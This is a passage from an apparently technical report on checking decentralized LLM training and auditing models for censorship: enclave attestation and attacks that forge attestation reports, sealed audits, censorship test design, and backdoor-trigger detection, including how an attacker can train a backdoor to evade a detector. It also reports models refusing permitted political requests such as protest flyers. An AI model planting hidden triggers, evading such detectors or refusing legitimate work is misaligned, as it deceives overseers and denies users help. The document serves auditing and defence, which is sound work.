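To attest a whole run, the coordinator would publish a training program with a reproducible build. Each participant would run it in an enclave that includes the graphics chips. The program would hash the starting weights, text and settings as it loaded them, then hash the finished update and include all the hashes in the enclave's signed report. The coordinator would accept only updates with valid reports. Averaging the updates wouldn't require an enclave, because anyone could repeat it if the coordinator kept them.

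In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a prototype of the participant's part on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. It can attest pre-training, fine-tuning, changes to a dataset and evaluation. Training sets are often too large for the enclave's memory, so the program reads them from a disk that the machine's owner could alter, and it reads the records in random order. The prototype therefore hashes each record as it is used and combines the hashes so that their order doesn't affect the result. For common operations, this added less than 11% to the running time. The paper's security claims do not cover physical attacks.

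If the hardware were sound, attestation would cover every contribution while adding about as much computation as replaying a tenth of them. A participant that added a hidden refusal to its update would have no valid report for that update. But all participants would have to run the same program, so they could no longer process extra text or tune their own settings, as Gauntlet allows.

No decentralized training run appears to have attested every participant. The projects described so far relied instead on scoring, checks on generated text or approved participants.

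Participants with older graphics chips could use an enclave on the main processor only to check their work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which fine-tuning runs at full speed on ordinary chips, which record hashes of their work for an enclave to verify. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the model and optimizer in the enclave, sends the heavy calculations to an untrusted graphics chip, and recomputes a random part of the results. An enclave could also replace the scrambled recording program in Liu and Sharma's system.

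### When the participant can open the case

Makers of server enclaves mostly designed them for cloud data centres, where guards and locked rooms keep attackers away from the hardware. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designs have moved towards very low overhead, even when this makes them less resistant to physical attacks. A customer therefore has to trust the cloud company to protect the machines. In a permissionless run, the person with physical access to a machine may be the attacker.

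*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on current Intel and AMD servers, first disclosed in October 2025. The researchers report building a device for under $1,000 that observes traffic between the processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for any software, even on a machine with no protection. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer.

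A dishonest participant could use a stolen key to submit a poisoned update with an attestation report that looks valid. The equipment needed to steal a key costs less than $1,000, which is 20 hours' rent at the $50 an hour that Cruz estimates for a Covenant-sized machine.

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) presented a still cheaper attack in *DDRop*. It uses a device with $159 of parts that someone can install in minutes, after which the attacker needs only software. On Intel's system, they started a virtual machine of their own with altered software and obtained a valid report containing the measurements of approved software. A dishonest participant could use such a report to pass off altered software as approved. Intel's optional stronger memory protection stops some of their other attacks, but not this one. They also interfered with protected machines on AMD's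 system, but demonstrated forged reports only on Intel's.

The chipmakers' responses offer little help to a permissionless run. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announces no planned fixes. AMD has sometimes done more than its stated scope requires. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a different attack that also needs physical access. For NVIDIA, Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against "basic physical attacks" but exclude "sophisticated" ones.

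A participant also controls the machine's ordinary software, which may be enough to defeat the hardware's protections. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that can read or change protected memory and forge valid reports. Another attack, *SKYFALL*, recovers data from AMD's protected machines. Some software flaws are easier to handle than physical attacks, because the maker can issue an update and verifiers can reject reports from older firmware. But an auditor examining an old run has to determine which flaws were unpatched when each report was signed.

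One response is to accept reports only from machines in known places. The Ritual developer found that every enclave network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could join or began to. Intel has specified a way for a hosting company to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools weren't available at the time of writing. In a separate project, Proof of Cloud, people verify in person that a hosting company controls a machine, which is hard to do for many machines.

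Attested hardware would suit a run like Orion-100B, which used rented machines in commercial data centres. It may strengthen the evidence about how the model behaves, but it would also make hosting companies gatekeepers again, which weakens the claim that nobody can stop the run.

For an open run, attestation is more useful alongside random replay than as a replacement for it. If a machine forges its attestation report to hide a wrong update, one honest auditor can still expose the error by repeating the step on another machine. Secrecy is different, because one compromised machine can leak everything it handles.

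### Audits inside a sealed machine

An enclave can also test a finished model, so that outsiders can trust the result without seeing the questions or the weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the auditor and the model's maker each check the enclave's report and then send in their files encrypted. The enclave runs the test, signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.

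Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's enclaves, which could not use GPUs. They had to compress the model to 4 bits per weight, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU. It generated 1.84 tokens a second instead of 202, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. At those rates, a censorship test of 400 questions with 300-token answers would take about 18 hours and cost only $7, but a 72-billion-parameter model would need a larger enclave, preferably with GPUs.

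Trask and colleagues used such a chip in a pilot reported in November 2026. They believe it was the first use of enclaves to test a proprietary frontier-class model while hiding the model from the organization that supplied the questions and the questions from the model's owner. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 with unpublished safety questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, judged the answers. A second evaluation, with Singapore's AI safety institute, used prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

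The evaluators still had to trust Google. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The physical attacks suggest that a cloud company willing to tamper with its own servers could defeat an enclave alone, although Trask and colleagues argue that it would have to collude with a chipmaker. Google had much to lose and no obvious reason to tamper with its servers, but the chip couldn't guarantee that it hadn't.

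As with zero-knowledge proofs, attestation adds little to a public test of an open-weight model. It is more useful when the questions have to stay secret, because a developer who knew the 400 questions could train the model to answer them well and still censor everything else. But a signed result doesn't show that the questions were good. An auditor could also run several tests and publish only the most flattering result, unless the log lists every test started.

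### Hosting a model without reading the prompts

Covenant-72B's weights take up 144 gigabytes, more than most laptops can hold in memory, so Gladstein's dissident may have to use somebody else's machine. With attested hosting, the user's software checks the enclave's report, then encrypts the question so that only the enclave can read it. If the protection holds, the machine's operator can't see the conversation.

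The report can also cover the weights and the system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally don't see. This matters for censorship because a host could use the system prompt to instruct an open model to avoid a subject. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the question, the model and the model's audit result. A user could then confirm that the audited model produced the answer.

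Several services already offer part of this. Microsoft's Azure Confidential AI Inferencing publishes a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, software and system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Users can check the enclave against that policy. Meta uses enclaves for Private Processing in WhatsApp.

Chutes is closer to decentralized training, because it runs models on machines owned by independent miners. Agar describes the company's system in *I built an open-source TEE stack for confidential GPU compute*. Users can fetch current reports from the processor and graphics chips and compare them with a public list of accepted measurements. The source code is also public, but the builds aren't yet reproducible, so users can't confirm that the published code produces the listed measurements. A company server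 checks each machine's report at startup and holds the passphrase that unlocks the machine's disk, so the company keeps a central role.

A valid attestation report may come from a different machine than the one the user ends up connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that connects users to enclaves. An attacker could let a user verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

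Attested hosting is better than ordinary hosting for most people because it stops an operator from simply reading stored conversations. It is a weaker defence for a dissident whose own government can order a local data centre to let it in. De Meulemeester and colleagues list such orders among the ways an attacker could get access to the hardware. A smaller model on the dissident's own machine may be safer, if it is good enough for the task. Hosts may also learn about users in ways that encrypted memory doesn't prevent, such as through the software around the model.

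### Who still has to be trusted

Users must first trust the chipmaker, because outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers of Intel's and AMD's systems from source code. Trask and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that these layers are identical for every customer, which makes it hard for a cloud company to use them against one victim. NVIDIA's system is also hard to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of it, describes it as proprietary and highly complex.

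The signing keys are a separate risk, because a stolen key can make false reports look genuine even if the chip's design is sound. The Ritual developer suspects Intel and AMD keep copies of the root keys for their processors, which a government could demand. The developer calls this speculative, but it matters to people who fear a government with power over the chipmaker.

Somebody also has to review the measured code. With reproducible builds, one honest person who compiles the program can expose a mismatch between the published code and the measurements. Finding a harmful instruction in the published code takes more work. If the training program contains a line that skips every web page that mentions a particular strike, every honest participant's chip will still sign an accurate report that it ran that program.

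## Testing the finished model for censorship

An auditor can test a model for censorship by asking it questions, without knowing anything about its training. This also catches problems that replay and attestation don't cover, such as stock refusals in the chat data. The test requires only black-box access, meaning the ability to query the model, so anyone can repeat it on published weights. It will almost certainly miss refusals that need a secret trigger, which require other methods.

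Researchers developed most of the published tests on conventionally trained models, many of them Chinese, but the methods work on any model. To check the claim suggested earlier, about 400 questions on protests, police violence and named leaders in six countries, an auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Write the questions, the facts that a full answer must contain and the marking rules, and publish a hash of them before testing.
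2. Give each question a counterpart that differs only in the country, party or person it names.
3. Translate both versions, and ask native speakers whether either became harsher in translation.
4. Put every question to the exact file named in the claim, many times, in a fresh conversation each time.
5. Score refusal, accuracy and slant separately.
6. Have people mark a random sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and compare their marks with those of any automated judge.
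7. Put the same questions to control models from other developers and countries.

### Choosing the questions

Auditors who write their own list of sensitive topics will miss the ones they have never heard of, so records of past censorship are a better source. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), took 145 questions from three sources: events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), used 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives censored articles. An auditor covering six countries would need a comparable record for each, and the test would miss any topics those records left out.

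The rules for marking answers have to be specific. Under Pan and Xu's rules, for example, an answer about Gao Yu must say that she is a journalist and was arrested.

A censorship test needs comparison questions because some models avoid politics altogether. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) pairs each of 32 questions on subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party with a question about a similar subject elsewhere. The questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, for example, have counterparts about Kent State University, where American soldiers shot student protesters in 1970. The two events differ greatly in scale, so a fair marker would check whether the model states the established facts about each and would not expect the same tone.

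Frank also worded each topic in four ways, from neutral to provocative, which helps separate political censorship from general caution. Chinese models sometimes refused even to answer the plain question of what happened at Tiananmen Square. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only accusatory or provocative wordings, such as those calling Xi Jinping a dictator.

Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried two ways to tell censorship from caution. They moved themes that are sensitive in China to other countries, including France, Russia and Israel. They also removed the contentious wording and asked only whether the model can answer questions about the topic, counting a refusal as censorship. This second check is quick, but a model could agree to discuss a massacre and then give an evasive account of it, and they deliberately left slanted answers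 out of their study. They also used a DeepSeek model to rewrite the prompts, so anyone using a set made this way should check whether the rewriting softened any questions.

### Languages, repeats and settings

GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions in English, but in Chinese it refused to answer questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. An English-only audit would have missed these refusals. Pan and Xu also found more refusals in Chinese than in English, although the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. A model can also pick up a slant from state media in its training text, and that slant can vary with the language of the question.

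Answers vary between attempts because the program picks each token partly at random. If a model refuses a certain question one time in ten, a tester who asks it five times has a 59% chance of seeing no refusals, but one who asks 100 times will almost never miss the problem. Pan and Xu generally used 100 separate conversations per model.

Settings can affect compliance as much as the choice of model does. SpeechMap, an open project that asks models to write contentious speech, found that xAI's Grok 4.20 fully complied with 98.2% of requests when it reasoned before answering, but only 62.6% when it answered directly. Hermes 4.3 also has both modes, so an auditor has to test both.

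The company that hosts a model may add its own filters. When Qiu and colleagues queried DeepSeek-R1 through the developer's service, the service blocked four topics with an error message before the model answered. Pan and Xu saw consumer services delete whole conversations. To test the weights alone, an auditor should download them and run them on a machine without such filters. A test of a hosted service covers the model and any filters together, which may be what matters to the service's users.

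### Refusals, errors and omissions

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. When asked questions in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American models at most 2.8% of the time. These figures are weak evidence about current models, because most of the models tested date from 2023 and the newest are GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model from 2025.

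The Chinese models also gave completely inaccurate answers more often, at rates of 8% to 22% compared with 6% to 10% for the other models. A test that counts only refusals would miss these answers. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another, asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall and praised the government for managing the internet lawfully.

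The ranges for inaccuracy overlap, and a weak model can make mistakes for reasons other than censorship. To check for this, Pan and Xu included 30 less sensitive questions among the 145. The gap in refusals was much smaller on those questions, which suggests that poor general ability or a different market can't fully explain the gap. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, refused the least. Pan and Xu think regulation may be an important cause, but say their comparison can't establish this.

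The DeepSeek audit shows that counting refusals can miss material left out of an answer. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Qiu and colleagues could compare the reasoning with the answer. In early 2025, they asked it in Mandarin to comment on each of their 646 topics. For 12 topics (1.9%), the service returned an error or a blank. For another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its key words. Counting only the errors and blanks would have found 12 of these 84 cases.

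Matching words is a crude measure because an answer can discuss an event under another name, or mention it and still mislead. The comparison with ordinary topics is also weak. Qiu and colleagues found no suppression on 20 topics unrelated to China, but if the true rate were about 13%, the same as for the sensitive topics, a sample of 20 would still show no suppression about 6% of the time.

Pan and Xu report that DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, far above the 1.9% in the audit by Qiu and colleagues. The two studies used different questions and different definitions of refusal. Pan and Xu count short apologies as refusals, while Qiu and colleagues count only errors and blanks and put irrelevant answers in a separate category. Readers therefore can't compare refusal rates from different studies without knowing what each one counted.

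An auditor could compare reasoning with answers in Hermes 4.3 too, since it can display its reasoning. A mismatch would be a useful warning, but a model can leave the same fact out of both its reasoning and its answer, so a match would prove little.

### Help with criticism

Activists also need help with tasks, and the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models give it. In March 2026 the Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, put seven kinds of request to ten commercial models, including one from Meta. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place it named four targets, such as the head of state or the government, and it made every request five times, which produced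 13,524 usable responses.

The models refused 14% of requests for a protest flyer or satirical limerick about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address, so the models were not simply applying the user's local law. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, once saying that it couldn't make one about "any other political leader". It made all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

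Two other kinds of request showed no such gap in refusals. The models refused to give a political opinion 41% of the time for both groups of countries, and refused requests involving violence more than 90% of the time for both. But when they did give opinions, they were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments, and more likely to say that users should not protest against the restrictive ones, often because of the legal or physical danger. An auditor who counted only refused opinions would have missed both this difference and the gap in help with flyers and limericks. Factual questions wouldn't reveal the gap in help either, so auditors need to test separately whether a model will help a dissident write a leaflet.

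The cause of the gap is unknown. The Board lists training data, alignment and deliberate restrictions as possibilities. Some refusals mentioned danger to protesters, which may reflect caution on the user's behalf, but a model's stated reasons are not a reliable guide to why it refused. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protections for speech, so local law can't be the whole explanation. The study is smaller than its 13,524 responses suggest, because the main result comes from two request templates and ten places.

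### When a model answers everything and still censors

Frank's study is the most direct evidence that refusals and censorship can move in opposite directions. It tested nine open-weight models from five companies on 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese. An automated judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each answer for steering from 1 (neutral facts) to 5 (party talking points that deny established facts). The results for Alibaba's Qwen family were:

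| Model | Released | Refusals | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Every model scored about 1 on the matched questions about other countries. An audit that counted refusals would have rated the newest Qwen models the least censored, even though their answers about China followed the party line most closely.

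Frank, the study's only author, sums this up as a fall in refusals from 25% to 0% across three generations and calls the trend suggestive. But the rate first rose from 6% to 25%, and the number of refusals is tiny. If two models were equally likely to refuse, four refusals between them would all come from the same model about one time in ten. The judge also considered two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, both short scripts, close to refusals. Steering was already high in the oldest model, and nobody checked the perfect scores of 5 against human ratings.

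The human ratings in the same study are better evidence that a model can answer a question and still censor its answer. Two people independently coded 128 Chinese answers from four models, and each answer could fall into more than one category.

| Model | Refused | Propaganda | Accurate | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 94% | 3% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 0% | 78% | 0% | 41% |
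| GLM-4-9B | 12% | 0% | 88% | 3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0% | 9% | 34% | 59% |

GLM-4 was the only one of the four models to refuse anything, so a test that counted only refusals would have ranked it as the most censored. It was also by far the most accurate. The two raters agreed perfectly on refusals and well on propaganda, but much less on evasion. The sample is small, with 32 answers per model on eight topics.

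A model that repeats propaganda may lack the facts or may withhold them. GLM-Z1's good answers in English show that it had facts it withheld in Chinese. Frank also looked for withheld knowledge by suppressing the internal activity that distinguishes sensitive questions from others. Frank reports that this removed the censorship in four models and left three answering accurately. But in the human ratings for those three, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, which only weakly supports that conclusion. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but often described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen.

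Someone with white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and internal activity, can train a classifier to recognize politically sensitive questions from that activity, but its success doesn't show that the model censors them. Frank trained a simple classifier of this kind for each model, and it was 100% accurate on the questions used to train it. It was just as accurate at separating food from technology, and even at separating questions that Frank had labelled at random, because with only 48 questions and thousands of internal numbers it could fit any labels. The classifiers also mostly passed a harder test, which was to tell unseen sensitive topics from ordinary ones. However, a model can Answer questions that a classifier recognizes as sensitive, and Yi-1.5-9B answered nearly all of them.

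### Checking the judge

Four hundred questions in six languages, each asked 100 times, would produce 240,000 answers, too many for people to read. The simplest automatic method is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". This worked fairly well for Pan and Xu, whose results matched human and AI ratings more than 90% of the time when they also required refusals to be short. But it can miscount refusals by newer models, which don't always use standard phrases. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% by phrase matching but 20.9% according to AI judges, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, phrase matching found 7.0% and the judges found 11.5%.

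Language models make better judges, at least for refusals. The Oversight Board's classifiers agreed with people on 97% of 390 test responses, but they mislabelled 5 of the 184 responses that had complied. At that rate, a model that answered all 400 questions would appear to refuse about 11 of them, so someone has to read every reported refusal before publishing a result.

Evasion is much harder to judge. Gemini rated 45% of 96 answers as evasive, Claude Haiku 32%, and the human rater 16%. Two-thirds of the answers came from models whose internal activity Frank had altered. The human agreed with 14 of Gemini's 43 evasion labels. Most of the other 29 answers were incomplete or vague, and some were accurate. Gemini also produced the steering scores, so its overcounting of evasion may have inflated them.

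But the human rater found only 15 evasive answers, so Gemini caught nearly all of them. A judge like that could save people a lot of reading. They would check everything it flagged, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many evasive answers it missed.

The choice of judge can also change a ranking. When SpeechMap replaced GPT-4o with Grok-4.1-fast as its judge, about 5% of 569,000 judgements changed. The share of requests that models fully answered barely moved overall, from 63.8% to 63.6%, but one small Microsoft model gained 10.6 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 27.1% to 20.8%. SpeechMap's judge now comes from xAI, whose models are on the leaderboard. An auditor can avoid that conflict by choosing a judge from a company whose models aren't being tested, or by using several judges and reporting how far they disagree. The auditor should also confirm that the judge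 will classify the answers, since Frank found that some leading models refuse to classify answers about Chinese politics.

### How many questions are enough

If a model refuses none of n randomly chosen questions, the highest refusal rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the exact version of the 3/n rule given earlier, which is less accurate for small samples.

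| Questions answered without a refusal | Highest compatible refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 145 | 2% |
| 400 | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The newest Qwen models refused none of the 16 questions, but that result is also compatible with a true refusal rate of one in six. The same formula works for steering if people can agree on which answers are slanted.

A test result applies only to the kind of question sampled, so a broad sample can miss censorship of a narrow subject. Suppose one in 10,000 questions that people ask a chatbot concerns a certain massacre, and an auditor draws 3,000 questions at random. The sample will probably contain none about the massacre, so a model that always refuses to discuss it will probably pass. The auditor should draw a separate sample for each sensitive topic and language, and report each result separately.

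Repeating a question doesn't replace asking new ones. Pan and Xu's 100 conversations produced 14,500 answers for most models but covered only 145 questions. A model also tends to succeed or fail on questions about the same event together. Frank's 32 questions cover eight topics, so they provide less information than 32 unrelated questions would.

A claim about a fixed list avoids part of this problem. If the claim covers exactly 400 questions, the auditor can ask all of them, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from variation between answers and mistakes in marking. The auditor should still keep extra questions secret, as in the sealed audits described earlier.

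Frank's survey of 46 models shows how badly a small set of questions can mislead. It measured how much more often each model censored questions about China than counterpart questions. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 had a gap of 88 percentage points with eight questions of each kind, but 9 points with 32. One DeepSeek model's gap fell from 75 points to −3. The small set also hid real differences, since the gap for Baidu's ERNIE rose from −50 points to 74. Of the 38 models with usable results at 32 questions, 29 had gaps of no more than 10 points in either direction. Four had gaps above 20 points, including one American model, Amazon's Nova.

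Frank attributes the changes to noise, which is probably only part of the explanation. A model with a true gap of 9 points would hardly ever show a gap of 88 on eight random questions. The first eight questions may have been unusual, or the services may have behaved differently on the two occasions. An auditor can guard against both by repeating the test on another day with new questions on the same topics.

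### What RefusalBench measures

As evidence that Hermes 4.3 answers without censorship, Nous Research cites the model's score on RefusalBench, a test the company made. According to the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), Nous staff identified 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether each response is a refusal. Refusals lose credit except in three categories, including suicide and human trafficking, where they earn it.

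Nous Research's *Hermes 4.3 36B* reports 74.6% without reasoning and 72.3% with it, averaged over five runs, compared with 51.3% for Grok 4 and 11.3% for GPT-5. It labels these figures as the percentage of questions answered, which isn't quite right because of the three reversed categories. It claims the top score only among "non-abliterated" models, meaning those that haven't been edited to remove refusals.

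The improvement over earlier Hermes models is also smaller than it seems. The model card gives the previous best score as 59.5%, for Hermes 4 70B, but the technical report gives 74.3% for Hermes 4 14B. With 166 prompts, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so a lead of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance.

The score is good evidence that Hermes 4.3 refuses much less than most well-known models, but a comparison with Pan and Xu's results suggests it is poor evidence about political censorship. DeepSeek refused their political questions in Chinese about 36% of the time, and GPT-4o never did. Yet DeepSeek V3 scores higher than GPT-4o on RefusalBench (28.1% against 17.7%), where a higher score mostly means fewer refusals. The model versions may differ, but a developer can evidently relax a model's general caution while leaving political restrictions in place, or do the reverse.

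RefusalBench also doesn't check whether an answer is true, complete or fair. If a model blamed the victims of a massacre, the judge would record only that it hadn't refused. Nous Research has published the responses behind its scores, so an auditor can read them for slant, but only on the subjects the 166 prompts cover.

At least two unrelated benchmarks are called *RefusalBench*, so readers need to check which one a quoted score comes from. One, published in 2025, tests whether models answer from supplied documents when they can and decline when they should. The other covers biology research. Among nine models that reliably refused dangerous requests in that test, refusal rates for harmless ones ranged from 3% to 91%. A model scores higher on both tests by refusing at the right time.

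### Comparing the two versions of Hermes 4.3

Nous Research published evaluation outputs for both the Psyche version of Hermes 4.3 and the centrally trained one. But the model card gives no separate RefusalBench score for the centralized version, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two versions' refusals or political answers.

Such a comparison would require few resources. An auditor would put the same 400 questions to both versions and look at those that only one version refused to answer. Suppose there were 16 of these. If the two versions were equally likely to refuse, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur by chance about 2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time. The auditor could compare accuracy and slant in the same way.

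A clear difference still wouldn't show that decentralization caused it. Nous Research used the standard AdamW optimizer for the central run and its own DisTrO on Psyche, and divided the work among the chips differently in each. Two runs of the same method can differ too, because training is partly random. To separate these causes, somebody would have to train a third version with DisTrO in a single data centre, and preferably repeat each kind of run several times.

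If the two versions gave the same answers, that would be weak evidence that training on Psyche had not introduced censorship, at least on the questions asked. Both versions could still have inherited censorship from ByteDance's model. The auditor could check for that by also testing Hermes 4 70B, which Nous Research built on a different base model. If both versions of Hermes 4.3 avoided a subject that Hermes 4 70B discussed freely, the auditor would have reason to suspect ByteDance's base model first, although the post-training data also changed between the two releases.

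## Searching the weights for hidden triggers

A model that refuses only when a prompt contains a secret trigger would pass every test in the previous section, because the test questions wouldn't contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger is two specific words in a set order. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, so an auditor who tries a million random pairs covers 0.04% of them. The auditor also has to notice when a pair triggers the behavior, which is easy if the model refuses but hard if it slants its answer.

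These odds assume that only the exact trigger works, but backdoors often respond to other inputs too. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that fragments of a five-token trigger often set off the backdoor. In their smallest model, a single token did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful behaviour. If 1,000 of the 2.5 billion pairs worked, a million random tests would have about a 33% chance of hitting at least one. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

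A censor has reason to choose trigger words that people will type, such as the name of a banned party, and a good list of test topics might include them. A random string is more useful to someone who can insert it into other people's prompts, such as a host or the owner of a web page that an agent will read. Ordinary questions are very unlikely to reveal a random trigger, so the auditor has to look inside the model.

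### Making the model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files. The auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger or what it does. The scanner relies on their finding that backdoored models tend to memorize poisoned training examples more strongly than clean ones. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and records what the model writes, using 510 different settings for picking tokens. The output often includes whole poisoned examples with the trigger in them.
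2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the strings that recur most often.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidates and puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the output less random and unlike the model's normal answer. The model also processes it almost separately from the question, which is visible in its attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens when the model predicts the next one.
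4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence when triggered, and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. In one case it found a trigger that looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner outputs a candidate trigger that anyone can test, so an auditor can dismiss a false alarm fairly quickly.

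These results come from a narrow set of tests. All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and the same target sentence. By the formula in the previous section, zero false alarms on 13 models is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. A model that slants its answers in varied prose would be harder to detect than one that repeats a sentence. The method also fails if the model doesn't leak. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried to make one of their own backdoored models leak in this way, and only 1 of 512 samples revealed the backdoor.

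A clean scan still lowers the chance that a model contains a backdoor. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model contains a backdoor of the kind in these tests. If the scanner catches 88% of such backdoors and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1.3%. If it catches only half of the backdoors that a real attacker would use, the chance falls to about 5%.

The second figure is probably more realistic for a model like Covenant-72B. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning. A participant in a permissionless run would plant one during pre-training, with the poisoned examples mixed among a trillion other tokens. The tests don't show whether a model would memorize those examples strongly enough to leak them.

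### Comparing the model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues use a method that doesn't depend on leaks. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it until its internal activity matches the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and score how far their activity diverges on each prompt x:

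$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\left(1 - \cos\left(h_l^{\text{copy}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)$$

Here h is the vector of numbers that represents the model's internal state at layer l, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

The method narrows the search because the models also diverge on prompts close in meaning to the trigger. One test model had a backdoor that activated when a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above average, so an auditor would know where to look next. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, and the trigger prompts stood out clearly in all eight backdoored models.

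The results for censorship were weaker. Prompts about topics that are politically sensitive in China scored five standard deviations above ordinary ones on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, but less than one above on a DeepSeek model, where none of the ten most divergent groups was relevant. The method also can't show that anyone intended the behaviour. It would be little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because there are no related topics that could lead the auditor to it.

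The method ranks the 518 groups but doesn't determine whether a model is clean, so it has no false-alarm rate comparable to the scanner's. Even a clean model would have about 26 groups in the top 5%, so someone has to investigate the highest-ranked groups by hand.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knew about it and trained the Harry Potter model to stay close to a clean one. The table shows the more effective of the two versions they tried.

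| Effort to hide the backdoor | Fires when triggered | Fires by mistake | Rank of the Harry Potter group out of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Low | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| Medium | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| High | 13% | 2% | 86 |
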